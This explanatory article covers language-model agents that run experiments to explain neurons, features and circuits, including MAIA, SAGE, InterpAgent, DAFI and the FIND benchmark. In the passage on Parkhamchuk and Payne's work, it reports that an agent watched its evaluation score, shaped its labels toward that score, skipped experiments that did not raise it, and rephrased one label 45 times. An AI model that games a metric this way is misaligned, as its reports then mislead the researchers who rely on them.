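# Language-model agents that propose and test hypotheses about network mechanisms

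## Mechanism hypotheses and how they are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training creates the procedure a network follows, without anyone writing it, by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right. The result resembles a program with no comments or variable names. Researchers can read and change every number, but they lack an explanation of what the numbers are for.

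Researchers usually study a network's mechanisms by hypothesizing that some part of the network computes some quantity, predicting what changing that part should do if the hypothesis is right, making the change, and revising the hypothesis. Until recently, people did nearly all of this by hand. Interpretability agents, which are language models with tools for running the experiments, now do some of it.

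### Heads, neurons, features and circuits

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position in the text, and its layers update these vectors in turn. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and brings in processed information from those it weights heavily, which it is said to "attend to". The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which outputs a single number, its activation. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

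Neurons, attention heads and MLP layers are components, meaning parts of a network that can be studied and altered individually. They may not be the best units to study, because single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things. Many researchers concluded that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, with each concept spread over many neurons, so the field turned to features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a describable property of the input, such as the text being in French. To find features, researchers commonly train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

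That move is now in dispute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the dictionaries. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons on each token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. This is compatible with most neurons having one job, but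 it means there are many jobs to describe.

A circuit is the set of connected components that together produce one behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Localisation means finding which components belong to the circuit, and explanation means saying what each of them computes. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), software increasingly handles localisation, for instance by pruning the network's connections and testing what survives, while explanation remains largely manual. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanation is slow because people have to find patterns in large volumes of experimental results and then write new prompts to test each idea, so a single circuit has typically taken several researchers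 a substantial amount of time.

### How much a hypothesis commits to

A mechanism hypothesis is a claim about what a component or circuit computes that is specific enough to predict the result of an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the network's input or internal state. A list of important components alone does not meet this definition. Mechanism hypotheses vary considerably in strength.

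The weakest kind of mechanism hypothesis is a label for whatever activates a unit, such as "this neuron fires on names of months". The label predicts how the neuron will respond if someone edits the text, but not how the output will change if someone switches the neuron off. A hypothesis about functional role, such as "this head finds the month and copies it to the end of the sentence", does predict an effect on the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that a description can cover what activates a component, what the component does downstream, or both, and treats any description as a candidate until it has passed validation.

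A causal model is an even stronger form of hypothesis. It consists of a small explicit program with named intermediate variables and a map that assigns each variable to a place in the network. It predicts the output for any swap of any variable, so experiments can refute it in many more ways. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that a causal model with no internal structure is trivially faithful to any network, because it contains no claim about the mechanism. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis until one knows how easily its predictions could have failed.

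### Reading activations and changing them

A transformer ends by converting its last vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from the middle of the network, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Because the method reads the vector without changing it, it can't show whether any later layer uses the information in that vector.

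Ablation tests whether a component matters to a behaviour by removing its contribution and checking whether the behaviour breaks. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on its usual average value, so researchers often substitute that average instead. Ablation doesn't target a specific piece of information, though. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and removing a component disturbs whichever of these it carried.

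Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt such as "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries something that depends on the landmark. The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment can detect. An Italian sentence about the Colosseum, for example, would instead pick out components that deal with language.

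An interchange intervention applies the same operation to both the network and a causal model that represents the hypothesis. In the formal treatment, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the original prompt is the "base", and the intervention fixes some variables at the values they would have had on the source. The researcher makes matching swaps in the network and the causal model, then compares their outputs.

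### A worked example: adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The network gets every sum right, so we can't tell from its answers the order in which it adds the numbers. Suppose localisation has identified one important component in the middle of the network. One hypothesis is that this component stores *a*+*b* and *c* is added later, and another is that it stores *b*+*c* and *a* is added later.

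Suppose the base input is (1,2,3), for which the network normally outputs 6, and we patch in the component's activation from the source input (4,5,6). If the component stores *a*+*b*, the patch brings in 4+5 = 9, the network adds *c* = 3 from the base input, and the output is 12. If it stores *b*+*c*, the patch brings in 5+6 = 11, the network adds *a* = 1 from the base input, and the output is again 12. A researcher considering only the *a*+*b* hypothesis would count this as a success, even though the result supports *b*+*c* equally well.

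If we change one digit and use (4,5,9) as the source, the *a*+*b* hypothesis still predicts 9+3 = 12, but the *b*+*c* hypothesis predicts 14+1 = 15, so the output now rules one of them out.

For a source (*a*′,*b*′,*c*′), the predictions are *a*′+*b*′+*c* and *a*+*b*′+*c*′, which are equal whenever *a*′−*a* equals *c*′−*c*. The source (4,5,6) cannot separate them because every number is 3 higher than in the base, so the patched output shows how many of the inputs the component carries but not which ones. The source (4,5,9) separates these two predictions, but a component that stored *a*+*c* would give 15, the same as one that stored *b*+*c*. With (2,4,7), the inputs rise by 1, 2 and 4, so each combination of inputs gives a different output.

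| What the component stores | Output with source (4,5,6) | Output with source (4,5,9) | Output with source (2,4,7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *a*+*b* | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| *b*+*c* | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| *a*+*c* | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| *a*+*b*+*c* | 15 | 18 | 13 |

In a toy example like this, the inputs don't need to be chosen carefully, because about 93% of swaps separate *a*+*b* from *b*+*c* when all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9. But researchers usually generate ordinary-language prompts from templates in which several properties change together, and more prompts from the same template don't help separate hypotheses about those properties.

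Even with a good source, these patches cannot distinguish a component that holds *a* and *b* separately from one that holds their sum, because both give the same output. Telling them apart requires patching part of the component and checking whether *a* can change without *b*.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested hypotheses layer by layer. Their measure was interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines the same measure for its study of a Llama model. In GPT-2, the hypothesis that a layer holds the complete total scored perfectly at every layer, including early ones where the three numbers were still separate. The researchers could isolate each number up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, "first plus second"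 did better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But no partial sum was fully accurate in those layers. The network seemed to represent different quantities for different inputs, a possibility that the researchers' initial hypotheses did not include.

The direction of a patch also affects which components it identifies. Suppose an output needs both component A and component B. Heimersheim and Nanda show that pasting healthy activations into a failing run, one component at a time, will miss both, while pasting corrupted activations into a healthy run will find both. If either component is enough alone, the first method will find both and the second will miss both.

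*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that standard methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for machine-made hypotheses in any science. When several mechanisms fit the observations, the system should design interventions that separate them. This requires someone to think of the alternative mechanism first, as *b*+*c* had to be proposed before (4,5,9) could be chosen.

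### The best-known human analysis

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example of this work on a real language task, a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On sentences of this kind, it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

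Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes, working backwards from the output. Three heads in the late layers had a strong direct effect in favour of the right name. They attended mostly to that name, so the researchers called them name movers and proposed that they copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers tested this separately by calculating what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other heads detect the repeated name, and a further group, the S-inhibition heads, reduces the name movers' attention to it.

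The S-inhibition heads might pass on which name is repeated or where in the sentence it first appeared. As in the addition example, an ordinary change of prompt can alter both, so it may not show which signal matters. Wang and colleagues built sentences that reversed one signal and left the other unchanged. They found that both signals mattered, but position mattered more than identity.

When the researchers knocked out all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over the job. The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the full model's margin between the two names, but a search for counterexamples found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The researchers also skipped some checks on the heads that detect repetition, for lack of time. The most famous explanation in the field is therefore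 good but has known gaps, and an agent that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. Its fame is also a problem because a language model may simply remember it.

Analyses like this one take skill, patience and some imagination to think of other explanations. Language-model agents now attempt them, which raises the questions of whether the agents can do this work and whether they propose anything that people would not.

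## From one-shot labels to agents that run experiments

### What an agent decides for itself

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses experiments to run on a network, runs them with tools, and revises its hypothesis based on the results. It makes four decisions that a researcher would otherwise make: which inputs to try, which interventions to run, when to revise the hypothesis, and when to stop. Few systems make all four decisions, and some that their designers call agents make only one.

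A one-shot labeller is a language model that receives data about a component and describes the component in a single pass, without choosing which experiments to run. The data can include the results of interventions, as long as something else chose them. Haklay and colleagues built a one-shot labeller as a baseline for their circuit agent. A script ran patching experiments on randomly sampled prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 received all the results at once. Its descriptions scored about as well as the agent's.

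Automated circuit localisation runs interventions too, but it prunes connections by a fixed rule and makes no claim about what the remaining components compute.

A group at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, built the first interpretability agent and tested it in 2023 on FIND, a collection of functions with known workings. One-shot labellers already existed, and their failures explain much of how later agents work.

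### OpenAI's neuron explainer

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the method, which has three steps:

1. Explain. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 read these texts with the activation on each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron fires on.
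2. Simulate. GPT-4 then received only the description and some other text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Bills and colleagues also devised a causal score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, measured how far GPT-2's predictions shifted, and compared this with the shift from replacing the activations with their average. With a perfect description, the predictions would not shift. This test takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation.

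OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored badly, although over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that GPT-4 did worse than human describers. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Later agents made this step central to their design.

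Even high-scoring descriptions can be inaccurate. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the phrases that made the neurons fire. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this top-scoring group, the original scores had almost no correlation with the audit results (−0.1).

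Huang and colleagues give an example of this. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten texts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the label does well on them. The error can appear only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share *p* of all texts contain "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or about 5*p* when *p* is small. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the label would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. A test that used examples fitting the label would include "2001" in half of them and expose the error at once.

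A label fitted to a neuron's top-activating examples can fail on other inputs because those examples leave out similar inputs that don't activate the neuron and the many inputs that activate it weakly.

Even an accurate label of this kind describes only what makes a neuron fire. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and its label would be the same. When Huang and colleagues swapped neurons' activations between prompts in tasks such as "The year after 2023 is", they found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels.

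### How MAIA investigates a neuron

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which replaces the fixed set of examples with experiments. MAIA studies networks that process images. Its backbone (the language model that drives the agent) was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads both text and images. MAIA receives a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to, and writes short Python programs to answer it. An interpreter runs each program and returns the results, and MAIA then decides what to do next.

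The programs use two interfaces. The first, called System, gives access to the network under study. MAIA specifies a model, a layer and a neuron, submits images, and gets back the neuron's activation on each image and a copy with the most strongly activating regions highlighted. The second, called Tools, holds the functions for running experiments. An investigation can include these steps, in an order that MAIA chooses:

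1. MAIA retrieves the 15 images from a large photo dataset that activate the neuron most. It often starts here, and at this point it knows about as much as a one-shot labeller.
2. It writes prompts for an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to test a guess. If the neuron seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can request one on a pet and another on a child.
3. It edits an image to change one thing, for example replacing a dog on grass with a cat on grass. If the activation falls, the dog mattered and the grass alone was not enough.
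4. It asks a fresh instance of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted regions or say what several images have in common.
5. It records the images and activations it wants to keep in an experiment log. Later experiments can't use results that MAIA left out of the log.

Step 4 guards against confirmation bias by using a fresh instance that hasn't been shown the hypothesis. An instance that has spent several rounds on the bow-tie hypothesis may report bow ties in an ambiguous image. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA used this tool when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated.

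MAIA chooses which inputs to test, how to revise its hypotheses and when to stop. It can alter images but not the network's internal state, so its conclusions are labels for what activates a neuron, which is the weakest kind of mechanism hypothesis.

### How well MAIA's labels matched the truth

Nobody knows the correct label for a neuron in a trained network, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons whose correct labels they knew. Each was a program that used an object detector to find a chosen concept in an image and returned the detector's confidence as its activation. Some neurons responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog only when there was also a leash.

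Human judges saw the correct label next to two descriptions and picked the one that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, an earlier one-shot labeller, in 73% of trials, and to that of human experts in 53%. The experts were interpretability researchers with the same tools as MAIA, and judges preferred their descriptions to MILAN's in 83% of trials.

The result against MILAN is clear, but the comparison with experts is a tie at best. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, about 21, and ten judges assessed each comparison. With so few judgements, sampling error alone would be about seven percentage points in either direction, although the paper gives much narrower intervals. The judges also had to choose one description even if both were wrong, so their choices can't show that a description is right. The synthetic neurons responded only to concepts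 that an object detector can find, which excludes some things that real neurons respond to, such as edges or the radial pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle tyres.

For real neurons, the researchers used each description to pick generated images that should activate the neuron. In CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the average activation was 3.41 for MAIA's descriptions, 2.79 for MILAN's and 3.29 for the experts'. In ResNet-152, an image classifier, the averages were 3.50, 2.99 and 4.15, so the experts' descriptions did best.

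The team removed some of MAIA's tools to find out which mattered. MAIA's descriptions of CLIP neurons produced an average activation of 2.34 with only the photo dataset and 3.62 with only generated images. Replacing Stable Diffusion with a better image generator, DALL-E 3, gave 4.34. The ability to make new inputs clearly helped on CLIP, but on ResNet-152 the two restricted versions were almost equal, at 3.53 and 3.56. Neither restricted version matched the complete set of tools on average.

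MAIA's failures came from both its tools and its reasoning. The image editor sometimes failed to carry out unusual instructions, such as replacing a person with a vase, and MAIA then drew conclusions from an image that didn't show what it had requested. The team prompted MAIA to request replacements rather than removals, which helped somewhat. MAIA also showed the confirmation bias that the fresh instance was meant to prevent. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any photo had, and immediately settled on a label specific to that scene. The fresh instance can correct a biased reading of an image, but it doesn't affect when MAIA stops.

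One application of MAIA measured whether its findings could improve a classifier, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's view of a label's wording. The researchers trained a network to recognise four dog breeds from images in which each breed usually appeared against the same type of background. MAIA examined 50 neurons and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to the breed whatever the background. A simple classifier using only those neurons was 83.7% accurate when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method from the same data. MAIA's experiments had apparently distinguished responses to breed from responses to background, which usually occurred together in the training images.

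Researchers still use MAIA with newer backbones. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, runs it on local models to label visual concepts and instructs it to conclude after 25 rounds, so the agent no longer fully decides when to stop.

### Agents that describe features in language models

An agent studying a language model can write its own test sentences, so it doesn't need an image generator. The systems built since late 2025 vary in how much they use this ability.

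*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives several labels to a neuron that responds to unrelated things, because a single label tends to blur them together. GPT-4o first writes a broad description of the texts that activate the neuron most, including every plausible pattern, and then splits it into single-sentence conditions. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, and the most central sentence in each group becomes the starting label for one of the neuron's meanings. GPT-4o then rewrites each label up to five times, producing eight candidates each time and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B received six labels, including ones for the "#" that begins a comment in Python code, the "+" that marks added lines in a record of code changes, and unfinished fragments of code.

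Rewriting the labels raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in all three models tested. The baseline was NeuronScope without the rewriting step, so the gain measures the effect of rewriting, not the advantage over an ordinary labeller. Choosing the best of up to 40 candidates would also raise the score somewhat by luck, unless the final test used fresh text. NeuronScope found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama and just over two in the other models, but these numbers partly depend on GPT-4o's wording because they come from clustering its sentences about each neuron. NeuronScope's designers call it a multi-agent framework, but by the definition above it is a labeller that revises its labels, because it scores them on existing text and never chooses an input.

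*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to describe sparse autoencoder features. It starts with four rival explanations. To test an explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right. It measures the activation, then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and runs another test. The baseline was a one-shot label from the same model, in the style of Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. One such label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation from either, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". The top-activating examples had contained nothing to rule out the broader label.

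SAGE's gains depended heavily on the measure. Han and colleagues measured how often new text written from a label activated the feature. This rate rose from 0.12 to 0.67 in the deepest layer tested in GPT-OSS-20B. They also measured how well the label predicted activations on existing text, where the gains ranged from zero to 0.18 across models and layers. The larger gain on the first measure is unsurprising because that test closely resembles SAGE's own procedure. It is also the measure that can catch an overly broad label.

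InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, introduced in May, also keeps competing hypotheses. For each one it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't, and its tests include edge cases and adversarial prompts designed to break the hypothesis. It then ranks the hypotheses on seven metrics:

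- whether a language model can use the hypothesis to pick out activating texts
- whether a language model judges that randomly highlighted words in those texts fit the hypothesis
- how much more coherent with the hypothesis a language model rates activating texts than other texts
- how much closer the hypothesis is in meaning to activating texts than to others, according to a text-embedding model
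- whether the difference in activation between predicted positives and controls is statistically significant
- how large that difference is
- a language model's overall rating of the hypothesis

InterpAgent looks at a hypothesis's weakest metrics, proposes revisions, and repeats until the best hypothesis stops changing or a fixed budget runs out. If two hypotheses with different meanings score about equally well, it reports both. It can also test a feature's effect on the output by steering (adding the feature's direction to the model's activations), but by default the result doesn't affect how hypotheses are ranked.

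In one example, the one-shot label said a feature responded to "knowledge and understanding" expressions about technology and troubleshooting, but InterpAgent found that the main trigger was informal French. Later revisions weren't always better. For the third revision, the prompts that should have activated the feature activated it less than the control prompts did.

A refined hypothesis beat the one-shot label for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the backbone, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are much weaker evidence for refinement than they seem, because each one-shot label was compared with up to four refinements. If all five hypotheses were equally good and ranked at random, a refinement would come first 80% of the time. Refinements of the same label are probably similar and tend to win or lose together, which would lower that figure, so there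 may be a real gain, but the win rates don't establish one. With GPT-4o mini in one layer, the one-shot label came first for 39.1% of features, and no single round of refinement did so for more than 18.1%.

Other researchers had spent about a day analysing a small transformer by hand and identified four neurons that help it close quotation marks in code. InterpAgent's search component found two of the four in under two minutes. It looks for neurons whose activity differs between categories of prompts, such as strings in single and double quotes. One of the neurons it missed fires on both types of quote, so its activity doesn't distinguish those categories. People had chosen the categories, and their choice limited what the system could find.

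| System | Test inputs | Interventions | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's explainer (2023) | Existing text | None when writing labels | After one pass |
| NeuronScope (2026) | Existing text | None | After at most five rewrites |
| SAGE (2025) | Written by the agent | None on internal state | When it has accepted or rejected every explanation, or at a turn limit |
| InterpAgent (2026) | Written by the agent | Optional steering | When the best hypothesis is stable, or at a budget limit |
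| MAIA (2024) | Generated and edited by the agent | Changes to images only | When the agent decides |

### An agent that only matched the labeller

Parkhamchuk and Payne reported a less favourable result on the forum LessWrong, from a project that began in autumn 2025. They first examined labels from Delphi, a widely used one-shot labelling library from the research group EleutherAI. Labels for 19 of 50 features in Gemma-2-2B (38%) failed their criteria. Seven labels had the wrong breadth, seven described inputs when the feature was about predicting the next token, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

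They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could write positive, negative and adversarial examples, look at weak activations as well as strong ones, and steer the model. On 27 features, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing and evaluating the labels, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi averaged 83.8%. Interpretability researchers who wrote labels by hand, with access to prompt testing and steering, averaged 67.6%.

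The agent caused some of this. It lost early findings during long runs and sometimes replaced a correct label with a worse one. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times seeking a two-point improvement, without running another experiment.

But the score looks like the larger problem. It measures how well a language model can use a label to predict which existing texts, and which words in them, activate the feature. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% at picking out activating texts. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. If the feature responds to all three phrases, the human label is more accurate, and a competent reader would predict at least as well with it. The low score suggests that Haiku used the longer description poorly. For another feature, a human correctly wrote that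 it anticipates words related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%.

The score also affected how the agent behaved. The agent could check its score as it worked, and over successive versions its labels came to resemble Delphi's. It rarely used steering, which could have identified the features that predict the next token, because describing effects on output did not raise the score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

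One reservation is that Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the human labels better by criteria they had written themselves. Another is that a stronger model might have handled the longer labels properly. Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that many features are too messy for any short label to score well, which they call weak evidence for a ceiling. Whatever the cause, a tie on this score is a poor guide to whether the experiments improved the agent's understanding of the features.

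*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a separate reason to distrust such scores. It compared normal sparse autoencoders with versions that had some parts frozen at random values, and features from both received similar interpretability scores. Apparently, a label can score well even when training did little to shape the feature it describes.

### Scores that give credit for experiments

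Two studies from September 2026 use measures that the Delphi comparison lacked. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that writes three hypotheses for each feature: what activates it, what it does to the output, and how the two are related. For example, a feature might fire on words about cats and make affectionate words such as "cute" more likely. For up to ten rounds, DAFI decides which of the three hypotheses to revise and what to test next, including where and how strongly to intervene.

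To score the input hypothesis, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't. If *A* is the share of the first group that activates it and *B* is the share of the second group that doesn't, the score is 2*AB*/(*A*+*B*). A label that gets every positive right but only half of the related negatives scores 0.67. If a feature has two unrelated meanings and the label covers only one, the score may not reflect the omission, because neither set of prompts is likely to include the other meaning.

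With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its backbone, DAFI scored 91.4% on inputs, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. On outputs, it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a method without repeated revision. DAFI had an advantage because it used these scores as feedback while it worked. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, scored 94.0% on inputs and 54.8% on outputs with only basic instructions, but it was tested on just 25 features and used about 17 times as many tokens. Among features with reliable input and output labels, 70.7% had input and output meanings that weren't equivalent, a difference that a labeller describing only inputs would miss.

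In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) reversed the task by giving an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asking it to find the best matching feature among 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents wrote their own test texts and decided how many queries to make and when to stop. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 out of 100 overall, and Claude Opus 5 scored 65.4. Features that human experts chose scored 85.6.

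Most agents were good at finding features that respond selectively to a concept. Kimi K3 scored 92.9 on this part, close to the experts' 98.9. The gap was much larger when Tan and colleagues steered the model with the chosen feature and measured how much more of the concept appeared in its output. The best agent here, Grok 4.6, scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts. The agents designed useful contrasts but often misread the measurements.

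Part of the steering gap may come from the benchmark's design. The agents searched with a probe that returned activations, not steering results, while some of the expert features came from public presets that people had already selected for steering. The expert features are also only a human reference, so an agent that picked a different feature might have found a worse one or one that the experts overlooked. Measuring agreement with the experts doesn't show which.

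## Networks and functions whose workings are known in advance

Because experts' descriptions can be wrong too, researchers also test agents against ground truth, meaning facts about a function or network that are known because someone built them in. Rott Shaham and colleagues did this on a small scale with the synthetic neurons they made for MAIA. Larger tests use functions that an agent can query but not inspect, small transformers that run a known program, or full-size language models trained to have a hidden behaviour. These tests differ a good deal in what the builders know about the function or network, and in how informative a high score is.

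### Functions that an agent can only query

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions for an agent to investigate. The agent has one command, which runs a function on inputs the agent chooses and returns the outputs. It cannot see the function's code or internal state. It experiments until it is ready to describe the function in words and, for numeric and string functions, also in Python code.

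A thousand of the functions take numbers. Most are familiar ones such as straight lines, absolute values and waves, and 15% add or multiply two of these. Schwettmann and colleagues made some of them harder by adding random noise to the output, replacing the output with a nearly constant value over part of the range, or replacing the function with a small neural network trained to imitate it. Another thousand take strings. Some do one thing, such as reversing the string, but 70% chain operations. One function replaces *a* with *b* and then capitalises, turning "apple" into "BPPLE".

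The remaining functions take words and imitate parts of a language model. Some return a number between 0 and 1 for how closely a word relates to a concept, such as plants, or to either of two concepts. Others return a fact, such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception for some inputs. Vicuna-13B, an open language model, produces these outputs by following an instruction that the agent can't see. It gave an average score of 0.85 to words that people had linked to a concept and 0.08 to words linked to other concepts. Vicuna therefore follows its instructions well but not perfectly, so its outputs can differ from the ground truth, which is the instruction itself.

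In one run, GPT-4 investigated a function whose concept was road transport. It first tested "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" scored highly, at 0.98. It then tested other vehicles, including a bus, a boat, a train and a motorcycle, and concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This conclusion was close, but the score of only 0.13 for "train" should have suggested that the concept was limited to road vehicles.

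### How FIND scores a description

For numeric functions, the score is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the agent's code and the true function on inputs from −128 to 128, divided by the mean square of the true function's outputs. A score below 0.1 counts as a success. For string functions, the code must give exactly the right output on test strings.

The error threshold for numeric functions is lenient. One function equals 9.7 until about *x* = 4, falls to 0.7 by about *x* = 8, and stays there. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, so the drop was in its data, but its final code put the drop between −6 and 0. Applying the formula to that code gives an error of about 0.04, well within the threshold, because the code is right nearly everywhere else. Code can also pass while ignoring a corrupted stretch, since many are only 5 to 20 units long in a range of 256. For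 *f*(*x*) = |*x*|, code that ignores a corrupted stretch of 20 units has an error of no more than about 0.05.

Schwettmann and colleagues check the agent's written descriptions with what they call a unit test. A second language model reads a description and three input-output pairs, one from the true function and two from other functions, and picks the pair that fits the description. It does this for ten sets of pairs per function, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

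The researchers ran GPT-4 in three ways: as an agent with no starting examples, as a one-shot labeller with ten examples (two related to the function and eight unrelated), and as an agent that began with the same kind of examples. They used examples only for word functions.

| Functions and test | GPT-4 agent, no examples | GPT-4 labeller, with examples | GPT-4 agent, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
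| Numeric, code | 33% | | |
| String, code | 23% | | |
| String, unit test | 82% | | |
| Concepts, unit test | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Facts, unit test | 78% | 74% | 92% |

On concepts, the labeller did as well as the agent once both had the examples, so the agent's own experiments added no measurable improvement. On facts, experiments raised the score from 74% to 92%, probably because ten examples can easily leave out an exception that a few more queries would reveal.

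Schwettmann and colleagues report that their best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Any such figure depends on the test, as the two rows for strings show, and on the model. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 in every category, and the Llama 2 models often made up a function's outputs without running it. All of these models date from 2023, so how the agents failed is probably more informative now than how often they did.

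### Narrow concepts and hidden exceptions

The agents tended to begin with everyday words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". If the concept is road transport, "car" will score highly and the agent can then try similar words. If the concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*, everyday words all score near zero, so the agent cannot tell what to try next. This explains why two relevant examples helped so much.

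Exceptions are hard to find for a different reason. The first few results fit a simple rule, so the agent has no obvious reason to keep looking. One of FIND's functions returns the capital of any country unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined". There are about 195 countries, 12 of them in South America. If an agent tests ten countries at random, the chance that it misses the exception is

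(183/195) × (182/194) × … × (174/186) ≈ 0.52.

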